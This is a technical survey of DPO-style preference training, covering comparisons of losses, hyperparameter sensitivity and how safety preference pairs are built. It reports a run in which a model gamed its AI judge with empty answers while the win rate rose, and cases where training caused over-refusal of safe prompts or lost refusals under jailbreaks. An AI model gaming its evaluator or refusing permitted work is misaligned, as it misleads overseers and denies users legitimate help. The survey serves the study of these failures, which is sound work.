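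OffSeeker beat WebExplorer, an agent of the same size trained with online reinforcement learning, on three benchmarks and lost on the other three. On BrowseComp-ZH, it also narrowly beat an older 32-billion-parameter agent trained online. But online reinforcement learning raised the newer 30-billion-parameter WebSailor-v2 from 28.3 to 44.1 on that benchmark, far above OffSeeker. Comparing finished agents can't show how much of such a gap comes from the training method, but WebSailor-v2's own improvement suggests that online training can be worthwhile.

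OffSeeker also used the model's own samples, since its DPO pairs came from the model that DPO then trained. This puts it in the second row of the range, one step from the fixed public dataset. Zhou and colleagues list its search cost during training as zero, but producing the data had already required searches. Other teams can reuse the released pairs for free, though the pairs will be off-policy for their models.

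*Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested whether selecting the most informative samples makes better use of expensive judgments. In online DPO with models of up to 7 billion parameters, selection had no consistent advantage over picking pairs at random. The selection method picked the prompts on which the policy was least certain, then the pairs with the largest gap in implicit reward. In the harmlessness tests, each approach had the higher average win rate in 6 of 12 comparisons. With GPT-5-mini judging harmlessness, picking at random was ahead on all three models tested, by 85% to 66% on Qwen3 1.7B. The selection method also made each cycle of sampling and training about 20 times slower, at 181 seconds instead of 9.

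Selection did help prevent collapse. When Gemma 2B trained on random pairs with a safety reward model as judge, its average accuracy on general benchmarks fell by 9.6 points, though results differed greatly between the three seeds. With selected pairs, it didn't fall. A weak general-purpose judge produced a similar contrast for Gemma 2B and Llama 3.2 3B, but with stronger judges there was little collapse even with random pairs. Oh and colleagues tested only one selection method, so one that needs fewer resources might still be worthwhile.

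Online training can go badly wrong while its score improves. In one of the collapsed Gemma runs, the model's answers averaged 206 characters at the start. By step 300, 15 of 16 sampled answers were empty, and by step 500 all of them were, yet the win rate according to the judge had risen from 50% to over 70%. Fresh samples expose a policy's mistakes only if the judge recognizes them. Reading a few dozen samples during the run would have revealed the problem with almost no effort.

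## What controlled comparisons of the objectives found

Papers that introduce a preference loss usually report that it beats DPO, but these results often conflict. In *Insights into Alignment*, Saeidi, Verma and colleagues (2024) trained Mistral 7B on UltraFeedback with DPO, IPO, KTO and CPO, and KTO scored highest on nearly every benchmark, including MT-Bench. Meng and colleagues used the same data and nearly the same SFT model, but found that DPO beat KTO by 7.3 to 7.0 on MT-Bench and by 15.1% to 13.1% on AlpacaEval 2. Something other than the loss must have determined which method won in at least one of these comparisons.

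Three studies from 2026 controlled more of the details. Two compared many losses, and the third varied only DPO's settings.

### Eight losses from one starting point

*The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur* (Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues, 2026) compared eight losses on fixed preference pairs. DPO, IPO, SimPO and ORPO are pairwise losses, which depend only on the gap between the two responses' scores. The paper classes APO-Zero, NCA, Cal-DPO and ASFT as pointwise because they push the chosen response's score up and the rejected response's score down separately, though Cal-DPO also has a pairwise term. The paper did not test KTO, which is also pointwise.

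In the main chat experiments, every model was trained first with SFT on UltraChat, a set of about 208,000 conversations written by GPT-3.5, and then on UltraFeedback. Gorbatovski and colleagues tried at least six values of β for each loss, in most cases with three or four learning rates, and reported the best result. They tried only one learning rate for SimPO on Llama 3.1 8B. All the experiments together took 651 GPU-days.

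Using a shared SFT stage required moving ORPO's SFT term into a separate first stage. Gorbatovski and colleagues tested this change by training Llama 3.1 8B on only UltraFeedback in both stages. The AlpacaEval 2 figures in this section are length-controlled win rates unless stated otherwise.

| Training | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 6.7 | 3.5 |
| ORPO in one stage | 14.8 | 8.4 |
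| SFT, then ORPO with its SFT term | 13.4 | 7.7 |
| SFT, then ORPO without its SFT term | 24.1 | 15.3 |
| SFT, then DPO | 23.4 | 17.5 |

One-stage ORPO did best with two passes over the data, so too little training doesn't explain its lower score. Adding an SFT stage didn't help while the SFT term remained in the loss. With that term removed, ORPO matched DPO on AlpacaEval 2, where the standard error is about 0.8 points. In the main experiments, adding a parameter β to scale ORPO's log odds raised its score by another 3.5 points.

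Gorbatovski and colleagues suspected that the SFT term was redundant because ORPO's preference term already contains it. If $P_w$ and $P_l$ are the typical per-token probabilities of the chosen and rejected responses, the preference term equals

$$-\log P_w \;-\; \log(1-P_l) \;+\; \log\big[P_w(1-P_l) + P_l(1-P_w)\big]$$

The first part is the SFT loss per token, and the first two parts together are ASFT's preference loss. In the running example, the three parts are 1.90, 0.24 and −1.21, which add up to ORPO's preference loss of 0.93. But the third part cancels much of the first. ORPO's preference term depends only on the ratio of the two odds, so it stays the same if both odds halve. The algebra therefore doesn't show that ORPO still imitates the chosen response without its SFT term, and the evidence for dropping that term comes from the experiment.

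That experiment measured only chat, but Meng and colleagues credited the same SFT term for ORPO's good math scores. For chat, a team that can run SFT separately should do so. If it does, ORPO's remaining advantage over DPO is that it needs no reference model.

The SFT stage can be short. Gorbatovski and colleagues trained SFT checkpoints on between 1% and 100% of UltraChat, then trained each one with each of the eight losses. With 5% to 10% of the data, or about 10,000 to 21,000 conversations, most models reached at least 95% of their full-data score on AlpacaEval 2. Below 5%, DPO and IPO, which both use a reference model, declined least.

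### Pairwise and pointwise losses

The next table gives each loss's best result. The chat models are Llama 3.2 3B and Llama 3.1 8B. The math models are Qwen 2.5, and their scores are average accuracies over six benchmarks.

| Loss | Type | AlpacaEval 2, 3B | AlpacaEval 2, 8B | Arena-Hard, 8B | Math, 7B | Math, 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | pairwise | 11.4 | 26.8 | 19.0 | 30.2 | 32.8 |
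| IPO | pairwise | 11.2 | 28.2 | 19.1 | 30.0 | 32.3 |
| SimPO | pairwise | 10.6 | 27.7 | 21.5 | 28.9 | 31.5 |
| ORPO | pairwise | 10.7 | 28.3 | 20.9 | 29.7 | 32.8 |
| APO-Zero | pointwise | 10.4 | 23.2 | 17.3 | 28.4 | 30.8 |
| NCA | pointwise | 10.3 | 23.2 | 15.1 | 28.6 | 30.8 |
| Cal-DPO | pointwise | 10.6 | 23.2 | 15.2 | 29.4 | 31.0 |
| ASFT | pointwise | 10.6 | 20.8 | 13.5 | 29.0 | 30.8 |

At 8 billion parameters, every pairwise loss beat every pointwise one on both chat benchmarks, by about 5 points on average. The same split appeared with Mistral 7B and, in math, with the 14-billion-parameter model. At 3 billion parameters, the pairwise losses led by 1.4 points on Arena-Hard and 0.5 on AlpacaEval 2, but did no better than the pointwise ones on MT-Bench. On Reddit summaries, an easier task for the 3B model, seven of the eight losses had win rates between 90% and 93%.

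At 8 billion parameters, splitting the eight losses into pairwise and pointwise produces a larger gap than any of the other 69 ways to split them into two groups of four. That gives a p-value of 1/70, or 0.014. But the calculation treats each loss's best score as exact, so it doesn't account for chance variation between training runs.

The losses also differ in how they score a response, so the cleanest comparisons keep the score fixed. ORPO (pairwise) and ASFT (pointwise) both use log odds, and ORPO led by 7.4 points on AlpacaEval 2 at 8 billion parameters. Gorbatovski and colleagues also built pairwise and pointwise versions of two other scores. On math, the pairwise versions led by 2.4 and 0.9 points at 14 billion parameters, and by 0.3 points or less at 7 billion.

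Response length probably accounts for part of the gap in chat. At 8 billion parameters, the pairwise losses led by 7.4 points in raw win rate on AlpacaEval 2 but by 5.1 after the correction for length. Length can't account for the gap in math, where a program checks the answers.

### Why pairwise losses might do better

Gorbatovski and colleagues trace the gap to prompt-specific bias, the tendency of some prompts to get high scores for any response. This bias cancels in a pairwise loss, as β log *Z*(*x*) does in DPO's derivation, but not in a pointwise loss.

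Suppose the chosen response scores 3 and the rejected one scores 1. With β = 1, a pairwise logistic loss is 0.13. ASFT's pointwise loss is 1.36, mostly because the rejected response's score is above zero. If training lowers both scores by 2, the ranking and the gap stay the same, and so does the pairwise loss, but the pointwise loss falls to 0.63. For scores $s_w$ and $s_l$, the rate at which a shared increase changes each loss is

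$$\text{pairwise: } 0 \qquad\qquad \text{ASFT: } \sigma(s_w) + \sigma(s_l) - 1$$

A pointwise loss therefore uses some of the model's capacity to level out scores between prompts, which doesn't improve the ranking of responses within any prompt. If this explanation is right, the gap between objectives should appear only when the model's capacity is moderate relative to the task's difficulty. A small model on a hard task has too little capacity for the leveling, while a large model on an easy task has enough for both leveling and ranking.

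To test this, Gorbatovski and colleagues trained tiny networks with one to eight hidden units to rank two responses per prompt. Without prompt bias, all the losses gave equal accuracy. When half the prompts added a bonus to both responses, the pairwise losses gave clearly higher accuracy at three units but not at one, and the advantage disappeared above four. Pairwise training also left more prompt bias in the 8B models, as expected under this explanation, but the 3B results were mixed.

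The account lacks an independent measure of difficulty. Gorbatovski and colleagues call a task intermediate for a model after seeing a gap on it, so nearly any pattern of results would fit. The finding that pairwise losses do better on 7- to 14-billion-parameter models is better supported than their explanation for it.

### Twenty variants on grade-school math

*Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (Li, 2026) reports about 240 training runs in one codebase, using Qwen 2.5 Instruct models of four sizes and the GSM8K math problems. The preference pairs came from the models' own attempts at the training problems, while SFT used the reference solutions. The table gives accuracy on GSM8K. The only online method in it is SGRPO, Li's token-level version of GRPO.

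| Method | 0.5B | 1.5B | 3B | 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 19.6 | 31.2 | 10.7 | 75.8 |
| SFT | 34.0 | 54.4 | 18.4 | 76.4 |
| DPO | 34.0 | 49.1 | 14.4 | 83.9 |
| IPO | 34.5 | 52.2 | – | 81.4 |
| KTO | 33.8 | 51.2 | 15.3 | 80.2 |
| SimPO | 26.1 | 38.7 | 6.9 | 85.8 |
| SGRPO | 32.5 | 58.0 | – | – |

SimPO came last at the three smaller sizes and first at 7 billion parameters, where SFT dropped to last. Li concludes that rankings at 3 billion parameters or below don't predict rankings at 7 billion. The table is weaker evidence for this than it appears, though the conclusion may well be true.

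Li ran SimPO with β = 0.1 and γ = 0.5. Meng and colleagues recommend a β of 2 to 2.5 and found 10 better in some settings, and PyTorch's implementation defaults to 2.0. With Li's values, a pair reaches the target margin only when the chosen response's average log-probability per token is 5 higher than the rejected one's, which makes its typical token about 150 times as likely. With β = 2 and the same γ, the difference only has to be 0.25, a factor of about 1.3. Hardly any pair can reach Li's target, so the gradient weight stays near 0.6 for almost every pair, and training keeps updating the model on pairs it has already learned. When Gorbatovski and colleagues tuned SimPO for math on the same model family, the best β was 20. SimPO's poor results on small models are therefore little evidence against the method when it is run as Meng and colleagues recommend.

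SimPO's first place at 7 billion parameters depends on the answer format. The table's scores include only correct answers in the benchmark's expected format. Under a looser rule that extracts a number from the text, SimPO scored 81.0 and came fourth of five, while DPO led with 85.0. The 3B results depend even more on format. Before training, the 3B model scored 10.7 under the strict rule and 62.9 under the looser one. SFT and DPO seem to help in the table, but under the looser rule SFT lowered the score to 44.3 and DPO lowered it to 42.9.

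Li also trained the 7B models with LoRA and the smaller ones with full fine-tuning. The two methods gave similar results at 3B, but they could still differ at 7B, especially since the 3B scores mostly measured format.

Li's comparison also had a bug in its seeds, the numbers that fix a run's random choices. Preference training starts from the same weights every time, so the seed mainly affects the order of the data. The PyTorch component that determines this order uses seed 0 unless the training code sets another, and Li's code did not, so runs that were supposed to have different seeds were identical. Li fixed the bug and repeated the 1.5B comparison with three different seeds. SimPO's score fell from 43.4 to an average of 38.7, and KTO's three runs ranged from 48.9 to 53.2. At 3B, DPO's two runs scored 16.5 and 12.4, and the other methods had one run each. The 7B results predate the fix,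 so each is in effect a single run, and SimPO's 2-point lead over DPO is smaller than these differences between seeds.

Li's largest experiment compared DPO with 19 alternatives at 1.5 billion parameters, with five seeds each. None was significantly better than DPO, and SimPO was significantly worse. ORPO did best, at 53.9% against DPO's 49.8%, but its p-value of 0.013 met only the usual 5% threshold, not the stricter 0.0026 (0.05/19) that Li used. Li lowered the threshold because 19 independent tests at 5% have about a 62% chance of producing at least one false positive.

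A stricter threshold also misses more real differences. With five runs per loss and a typical standard deviation of about 2 points, I estimate that a variant would have to beat DPO by more than 5 points to pass. On Li's figures, the uncorrected 95% confidence interval for ORPO's gain runs from about 1 to 7 points. The experiment rules out a very large improvement at the settings Li used, but it could easily have missed a useful one of 2 or 3 points. The results are also inconsistent in a way that remains unexplained. For 12 of the 20 losses, all five seeds ended with identical training losses, which is a sign of the same bug, yet Li reports a spread in accuracy for all 12.

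On other tasks, the choice of method made almost no difference. After training on GSM8K, five of the 1.5B models scored within 0.54 points of each other on MATH, a set of 5,000 competition problems. The sampling error of a single score on that test is about 0.6 points, so the differences are too small to rank the models.

SGRPO's lead at 1.5 billion parameters is consistent with the other evidence that fresh samples help, though it took about six times as long to train as SFT. But the exact form of the online loss mattered a great deal, as two other GRPO variants reached only 39.6% and 5.2%.

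### How far DPO's settings matter

In *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape*, Mahadik, Golebiowski and colleagues (2026) kept the loss fixed and varied DPO's learning rate and β. They trained Qwen3 models of five sizes, from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, on about 259,000 public preference pairs from the Olmo project. They tested each model on four chat benchmarks scored by AI judges and seven benchmarks scored by fixed rules.

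The DPO settings mattered more than whether the model had DPO training at all. At 4 billion parameters, the model trained with the best settings would beat the SFT checkpoint in an estimated 73% of comparisons, and would beat the model trained with the worst settings in an estimated 85%. The model trained with the worst settings performed worse than the SFT checkpoint.

For chat, the best learning rate rose between 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters and then fell steadily up to 14 billion. The best β, averaged over all benchmarks, was 0.01 at every size, but this was the lowest value tested, so the true optimum may be lower. Gorbatovski and colleagues searched lower and found the best chat results at 0.003 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.005 for Mistral 7B. For math, their best values were 0.1 for Llama and 0.05 for Mistral. The common default of 0.1 is therefore much too high for chat in these tests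 but reasonable for math.

Mahadik and colleagues found that settings that work well at one model size often don't at another. They ranked the same nine settings by chat performance at each size. The rankings were similar at 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters, and similar among the three larger models, but every ranking from one group was negatively correlated with every ranking from the other. On the average of all benchmarks, the best setting at 1.7 billion parameters was the worst of the nine at 4 billion.

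The best setting also didn't transfer reliably between datasets. The best setting for the Olmo data was also best for UltraFeedback at 0.6 billion parameters, but it was the worst of the nine at 8 and 14 billion. UltraFeedback training took only 469 updates, compared with 2,031 for the larger Olmo dataset, which may be why the larger models did better with higher learning rates on UltraFeedback.

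Validation loss, the DPO loss on pairs held out from training, was a poor guide to the best setting. On average, the run with the lowest loss had a chat score 62% of the way down from the best to the worst. The chat benchmarks mostly ranked the settings similarly, with average rank correlations between 0.47 and 0.84. Rankings on the other seven benchmarks were barely correlated with each other, which is partly to be expected because those benchmarks test different abilities. At 4 billion parameters, the best learning rate for those seven was five times the best one for chat.

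Two AI judges from different model families ranked the settings almost identically for models with 1.7 billion parameters or more, but disagreed for the 0.6 billion model. This is another reason not to tune on a very small model.

Choosing settings from short runs worked better than borrowing them. After about 30% of training, the ranking of settings had a correlation of 0.63 to 0.90 with the final ranking, and at 4 billion parameters the top-ranked setting was also the best at the end. Mahadik and colleagues used one training seed per setting, so some differences between neighboring settings may be noise.

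### Why the comparisons disagree

Li used one learning rate for every model size and one β for every preference loss. Mahadik and colleagues found that the ranking of DPO settings reversed between 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, so fixed settings could make the ranking of methods change with size even if the methods were equally good. Gorbatovski and colleagues retuned at each size and saw no reversal: pairwise losses were level or slightly ahead at the smallest size, and their lead grew as models got larger.

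The two studies' results on pointwise losses are also compatible. In Li's 1.5B experiment, KTO, Cal-DPO and a version of APO all scored within 2.5 points of DPO, and Gorbatovski and colleagues also found little difference on small models. They did find a gap at 7 billion parameters and above, but Li's large experiment included no models of that size.

ORPO's results depend on the task. Li's version of ORPO kept the SFT term and came first on math, where plain SFT also beat DPO at 1.5 billion parameters. In Gorbatovski and colleagues' chat test, the same term lowered ORPO's score by about 10 points. Imitating the chosen response seems to help when that response is a worked solution and to hurt when the aim is to win comparisons.

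Results for SimPO differ mainly because of tuning. Meng and colleagues found it 4 to 6 points ahead of DPO on AlpacaEval 2, while Gorbatovski and colleagues found a lead of less than 1 point on Llama 3.1 8B. DPO's best β in the second experiment was very low, which suggests that many earlier comparisons underrated DPO. In *Intrinsic Mutual Information as a Modulator for Preference Optimization*, Liao, Zheng and colleagues (2026) varied DPO's β on Mistral 7B. Only 0.01 gave a relatively good MT-Bench score, and some other values left the model below its SFT starting point. Researchers who tune a new loss carefully but take DPO's β from an old recipe can therefore report a large gain even if the new loss is no better. Saeidi and colleagues kept β fixed, which may be why KTO looked so strong in their comparison.

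Reporting only the best run creates a subtler bias by favoring methods whose results vary a lot. ORPO had the highest AlpacaEval 2 score in Gorbatovski and colleagues' 8B experiment, at 28.3. But its three best configurations averaged 25.7, the lowest of the four pairwise losses.

Chat benchmarks scored by AI judges have further problems. Meng and colleagues found that MT-Bench, with only 80 questions, barely separates the methods, and they suspected that Arena-Hard favors long answers. Most of these chat comparisons also train on UltraFeedback, whose labels come from GPT-4, and use a GPT-4 model to judge the results. A loss that is good at copying GPT-4's preferences will do well in all of them, so papers that find the same winner don't independently confirm each other.

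With equal tuning, pairwise losses perform similarly, differing by 1.4 points on AlpacaEval 2 for the 8B model. A developer can often gain more from better preference pairs, as Geng and colleagues showed in experiments with small-model responses, or from a better learning rate.

### A protocol for a small team

A team testing whether an alternative beats DPO can avoid most of these problems with the equivalent of about 12 full training runs. Gorbatovski and colleagues' runs took 3 to 6 hours on eight A100 GPUs, so a model of up to 8 billion parameters would need roughly 300 to 600 GPU-hours, plus evaluation.

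1. Start both losses from the same SFT checkpoint of the model intended for release, and use the same pairs. Settings from a smaller model or another dataset are only a first guess.
2. Divide the evaluation prompts into one set for choosing settings and another for the final test. Include some tasks with checkable answers, and score those under both a strict and a loose format rule.
3. For each loss, try three learning rates with three values of β. For DPO on chat, 0.003, 0.01 and 0.03 are sensible values of β. For SimPO, start near 2 and set γ to about half of β. Stop each run after 30% of its planned schedule, and extend the range if the best value lies at its edge.
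4. Finish the two most promising runs for each loss, and choose between them by their responses to the first set of prompts, not by validation loss.
5. Repeat each winner with two more seeds. Check that the final training losses differ, because identical values mean that the seed isn't reaching the code that orders the data.
6. Compare the models on the second set of prompts with two AI judges, showing each pair of answers in both orders. Record answer lengths, and read a few dozen answers.
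7. Switch from DPO only if all three runs of the alternative beat all three DPO runs. If the two losses were equally good, this would happen by chance one time in 20.

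## Safety preference data and what it costs

The comparisons in the last section mostly measured chat and math. Training a model to refuse dangerous requests is more sensitive to who wrote the two responses in each pair and how much the responses differ. Poorly chosen pairs can make a model less safe even as the training loss falls, and pairs that work for one model may be useless for its successor.

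### What a useful safety pair contains

A safety pair is meant to make some kind of harmful answer less likely, so it helps only if the model would otherwise produce such answers. Suppose a model gives detailed harmful answers to 1 in 20 dangerous prompts and crude, abusive ones to 1 in a million. Making the detailed answers a hundred times rarer reduces them to 1 in 2,000, while the same reduction in the crude ones has no practical effect. The rejected answer should therefore be one the current model would produce, and the simplest way to get one is to sample it from that model.

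Safety pairs are harder to label correctly than ordinary pairs. A labeler can compare two summaries by taste, but comparing two answers about drug doses requires knowing what the developer allows. That takes a written policy and judges trained to apply it. In *Towards Safety Reasoning in LLMs*, Kumarage, Mehrabi and colleagues (2025) used five short policies, on hate and violence, fraud, physical harm, illegal activity, and helpfulness. They warn that safety policies are often vague or in conflict. In their appendix, the helpfulness policy has the same text as the hate policy. This may be only a copying error, but a judge working from that text would have no reason to mark down a needless refusal.

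The judge can be a language model. *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026) describes how the developers of these Japanese models sampled four answers per prompt and had the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b score their safety from 1 to 5. They kept a prompt only if its best answer scored above 3 and its worst scored at least one point below the best. This rule admits pairs scored 5 and 4, in which both answers are probably safe. Several experiments below suggest that such pairs are risky and that developers should also require a low score for the rejected answer.

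Safety data also goes out of date. Kumarage and colleagues trained a model on safe answers, then sampled and ranked its responses to 3,000 new prompts. The best and worst responses followed the safety policies almost equally well. Successful training removes the harmful answers that the next round would need as rejected examples, and a new base model makes different mistakes. The developer can reuse the prompts and policies but has to sample and judge new answers.

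### The model's own answers or a stronger model's

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *More is Less*, tested whether the best safety pairs contrast a strong model's careful answer with the target model's worse one. They used six models with 7 or 8 billion parameters from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families. They first ran SFT on 50,000 general and 50,000 safety examples, then ran DPO on pairs for the same 10,000 safety prompts, varying only the source of the responses and the method of choosing between them.

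The test used 100 prompts from AdvBench, a set of harmful requests. GPT-4o rated the harmfulness of each answer from 1 to 5, and the attack success rate is the share of answers rated 5. The averages below are over the six models.

| Chosen response | Rejected response | Average attack success | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred answer in the public dataset | Target model's | 57% | 31–69% |
| Larger model's | Target model's | 55% | 33–69% |
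| GPT-4o's | Target model's | 54% | 30–66% |
| Best from six similar-sized models | Worst from the same pool | 28% | 3–45% |
| Public dataset's human-labeled pair | Same | 26% | 4–41% |
| Best from all 11 models | Worst from the same pool | 22% | 4–39% |
| Target model's best | Target model's worst | 14% | 1–29% |

A reward model picked the best and worst answers in the two mixed pools and in the last row. Pairs generated entirely by the target model gave the lowest rate for every model. A second set of safety prompts showed the same pattern. On five general benchmarks, the source of the pairs changed a model's average by at most 2 points.

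The large gap between the top and bottom rows overstates the effect of authorship. In the first three rows, nobody checked whether the chosen answer was safer than the rejected one, so some pairs may have compared two refusals. The rows for the 11-model pool and the target model are easier to compare because both used a reward model. They differ by 8 points on average, but for three of the six models the difference is only 2 or 3 points, well within chance variation on 100 prompts. The full results have no row for the models before DPO, so they can't show whether the strong-model pairs did harm or just helped less.

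A second measure counts an attack as successful unless the answer contains a stock refusal phrase. On this measure, the 11-model pool did better than the target model's own pairs for five models and tied for the sixth. The self-written pairs still got better average harmfulness ratings from GPT-4o for all six. Models trained on their own answers seem to have avoided harmful content while using stock refusal phrases less often. Wang and colleagues report no test on safe requests, but this pattern makes blanket refusal an unlikely explanation for the low attack success rates.

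They attribute the failure of mixed sources to the model learning to distinguish which model wrote each answer. If GPT-4o wrote every chosen answer and the target model wrote every rejected one, GPT-4o's style predicts the label perfectly, while safety predicts it only on prompts where the target model's answer was unsafe. DPO can then reduce its loss by training the model to imitate GPT-4o's style, without teaching it much about which requests to refuse. When the same model writes both answers, authorship doesn't predict the label.

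Two measurements fit this account. The training loss fell almost to zero within the first few steps when GPT-4o wrote the chosen answers, but it fell slowly when the model wrote both answers in each pair itself. A linear classifier also separated GPT-4o's chosen answers from the rejected ones almost perfectly, whereas its scores for self-written chosen and rejected answers overlapped. Across all datasets and models, attack success was lowest when the classifier did moderately well. Pairs it could barely separate probably differed too little in safety for the model to learn from them.

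The evidence doesn't identify the cue. A classifier can separate two sets of answers by style or by safety, and only separation by style is a problem. Wang and colleagues tried to remove three possible cues from the pairs. The attack success rate was 51% with the original pairs, 49% after matching the answers' lengths, 60% after cleaning up the formatting, and 53% after matching the answers' relevance. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) concludes that the quality of the chosen responses matters most for DPO in general. For safety, however, a chosen answer from a better model didn't help unless something else made the pair informative.

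*Index SLM Technical Report* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways of making refusal pairs for a 1.9-billion-parameter chat model at Bilibili, a Chinese video platform. Either people wrote the refusals, or a system prompt told the model to refuse and its response became the chosen answer. The model assigned low probability to the human-written refusals, and training on them made it refuse too much and forget other abilities. Training on its own refusals had neither side effect, though the report gives no figures. *When Safety Becomes An Outlier* (2026) also samples every candidate answer from the model being trained. It then selects chosen answers that are natural and helpful as well as safe, so that the model does not learn refusal as a narrow, unusual response.

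### How refusal pairs reduced refusals

Safety training can make a model less safe even when the preference data is sampled from the model itself. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) gave the best-known example in *Unintentional Unalignment*. They took versions of Gemma 2B and Llama 3 8B that already had some safety training and sampled two answers to each unsafe prompt from the SORRY-Bench dataset. A judge model labeled each answer as a refusal or not, and refusals counted as better. When both answers had the same label, a general reward model chose between them.

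DPO on these pairs lowered the refusal rate on the training prompts from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma and from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama. The drop on held-out prompts was similar. Nothing in the data rewarded helpfulness, so a tradeoff between safety and usefulness does not explain these drops.

The cause was a lack of contrast between the paired answers, which were both refusals for more than 70% of the prompts. Training made both refusals less likely, including the chosen one, and the lost probability went to answers that complied (a harmful case of likelihood displacement). The same thing happened when Razin and colleagues trained the 1-billion-parameter OLMo to prefer "No" to "Never". The probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as low as 0.01, and "Yes" was among the words that became more likely.

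They derived a measure of similarity that predicts which pairs do this, the centered hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score. Let $H_w$ be the sum of the model's hidden representations over all the positions in the chosen response, and $H_l$ the same sum for the rejected one. Then

$$\mathrm{CHES} = \langle H_w, H_l\rangle - \lVert H_w\rVert^2$$

If the two sums are identical, the score is 0. If $H_w$ has length 10 and $H_l$ is perpendicular to it, the score is −100. A high score means the model represents the two responses similarly. The score also rises when the rejected response is longer, so Razin and colleagues used a length-normalized version to filter safety data.

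DPO on only the 5% of pairs with the lowest scores raised refusal rates. Keeping up to 15% also worked, but refusals fell again above that. Adding an SFT term to the loss also prevented the drop, though it raised refusals less than filtering did. Pairs with two refusals and pairs with two harmful answers generally had high scores, and training on either kind alone lowered refusals.

This leads to a filter that takes less work, which keeps only pairs in which the judge labeled exactly one answer a refusal. The same filter made Xu and colleagues' DPO model much safer.

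Razin and colleagues also ran DPO on pairs that human raters had labeled, with answers from many different models. Those pairs did not reduce refusals, which a simple rule against mixed sources doesn't easily explain. But Razin and colleagues counted refusals of unsafe prompts, while Wang and colleagues counted severely harmful answers to jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around safety training. A model that has learned a refusal style from other models might refuse unsafe prompts but still give severely harmful answers to jailbreaks.

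Later researchers mostly changed the loss. *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (2026) found that adding an SFT term largely prevented the chosen response's probability from falling. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) tracked chosen responses that lost probability in the first epoch of training on summaries. Under DPO, 99.99% of them lost more in the second epoch, compared with 10.91% under the paper's alternative loss. *Improving Safety Alignment via Balanced Direct Preference Optimization* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that models learn the two responses in a pair unequally, so it adjusts how strongly training acts on each.

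Filtering is still attractive because it works with any loss and takes little compute. *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* (2026) reports a scoring time of about 50 minutes for the general UltraFeedback dataset on eight H100 GPUs. On that dataset, keeping 90% of the pairs gave a length-controlled win rate of 8.1%, while keeping 50% gave 6.2%. Strict filtering is therefore useful for safety pairs but a poor default for other data.

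Training on safety pairs can also fail without any sign in the training metrics. *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2* (2026) reports three attempts to use DPO to teach a small Brazilian Portuguese model to refuse harmful requests. In the second, which used pairs from the model itself, the metrics were nearly perfect, yet the model refused none of 16 held-out harmful requests. The metrics measure only how the model ranks two given responses. As with the Hamiltonian cycles, a model can rank responses well while hardly ever writing the better one. A model that almost never refuses probably needs SFT on refusals before DPO can help.

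### When the model refuses too much

A model that refuses every request has an attack success rate of zero but is useless. *DOG-DPO* (2026) therefore also tests its models on XSTest, which includes 250 safe prompts that resemble unsafe ones, such as a question about how to kill a Python program.

Kumarage and colleagues showed how far safety training can go in this direction. They had several copies of a language model debate how a set of written policies applied to a prompt, then used the resulting reasoning and answers for SFT on a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model. They then ran DPO in two ways. In the standard way, they sampled several answers from the trained model and ranked them with a safety classifier. In the other, they used a separate procedure to produce rejected answers with clearly faulty reasoning. Over-refusal accuracy is the share of safe XSTest prompts that the model does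 not refuse.

| Stage | Safe answers, BeaverTails | Safe answers, WildChat | Safe answers, jailbreaks | Over-refusal accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before safety training | 76.0% | 31.0% | 51.1% | 98.8% |
| SFT on debated answers | 96.0% | 86.0% | 94.0% | 91.8% |
| Then DPO, clearly faulty rejected answers | 97.0% | 94.2% | 94.9% | 80.7% |

With the standard pairs, safety reached 100%, but over-refusal accuracy fell as low as 51.8%, so the model refused nearly half of the safe prompts. The sampled answers differed little in how well they followed the policies. A safety classifier ranking two acceptable answers will probably score the more cautious one higher, and DPO then amplifies that small difference, much as it increased the number of bold headings in Geng and colleagues' toy experiment.

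Razin and colleagues also trained on pairs of similar, mostly safe answers, and their models refused less. Opposite outcomes are possible because, when both answers are safe, the label contains almost no information about which requests to refuse. The model's internal geometry and incidental differences between the answers then determine whether it refuses more or less. A developer can't predict which will happen and has to test for both failures.

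Even the better DPO run was of doubtful value. It raised safe answers on WildChat by 8 points and resistance to jailbreaks by less than 1, but it more than doubled the refusal rate on safe prompts, from 8% to 19%. A team might reasonably have kept the SFT model instead. If it still wanted to use DPO, it could add safe prompts that look dangerous to the preference data, with a helpful answer as the chosen response and a needless refusal as the rejected one.

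### Tracing a lost safeguard to its data

Preference pairs collected for purposes other than safety can also weaken refusals. Dolci is the open preference dataset behind Olmo 3, a family of models from the nonprofit institute Ai2. In *Anatomy of Post-Training*, Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026) found that DPO on open preference data improved general ability but made four models, with 7 to 70 billion parameters, more likely to comply with harmful requests. The models also refused fewer safe requests, so the training had reduced refusals in general.

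Bhalla and most of the other researchers work at Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of neural networks. To find the cause, they used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into many features, some of which match recognizable concepts such as refusing or adding a link. They proceeded in four steps:

1. Run the autoencoder on the chosen and rejected answer of every pair.
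2. Group features that tend to be active together, and group similar pairs.
3. For each group of pairs, measure whether a concept is more active in the chosen or the rejected answers, compared with the rest of the dataset.
4. Predict that DPO will strengthen concepts that favor the chosen side and weaken those that favor the rejected side.

On Llama 3.1 8B, these predictions explained about 90% of the variation in how much the concepts changed after DPO. Predictions about particular kinds of prompts explained 58%. For refusals, the method identified groups of pairs in which the chosen answer complied with a harmful request and the rejected answer declined it. Goodfire's *Predictive Data Debugging* reports that Dolci has about 260,000 pairs, too many for a team to read through in search of such cases.

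Bhalla and colleagues then tried several repairs. The most reliable was reward shaping, which accounts for an unwanted concept inside the loss so that the model doesn't have to learn it. If $s_w$ and $s_l$ measure how strongly the chosen and rejected answers express the concept, a DPO loss with this correction is

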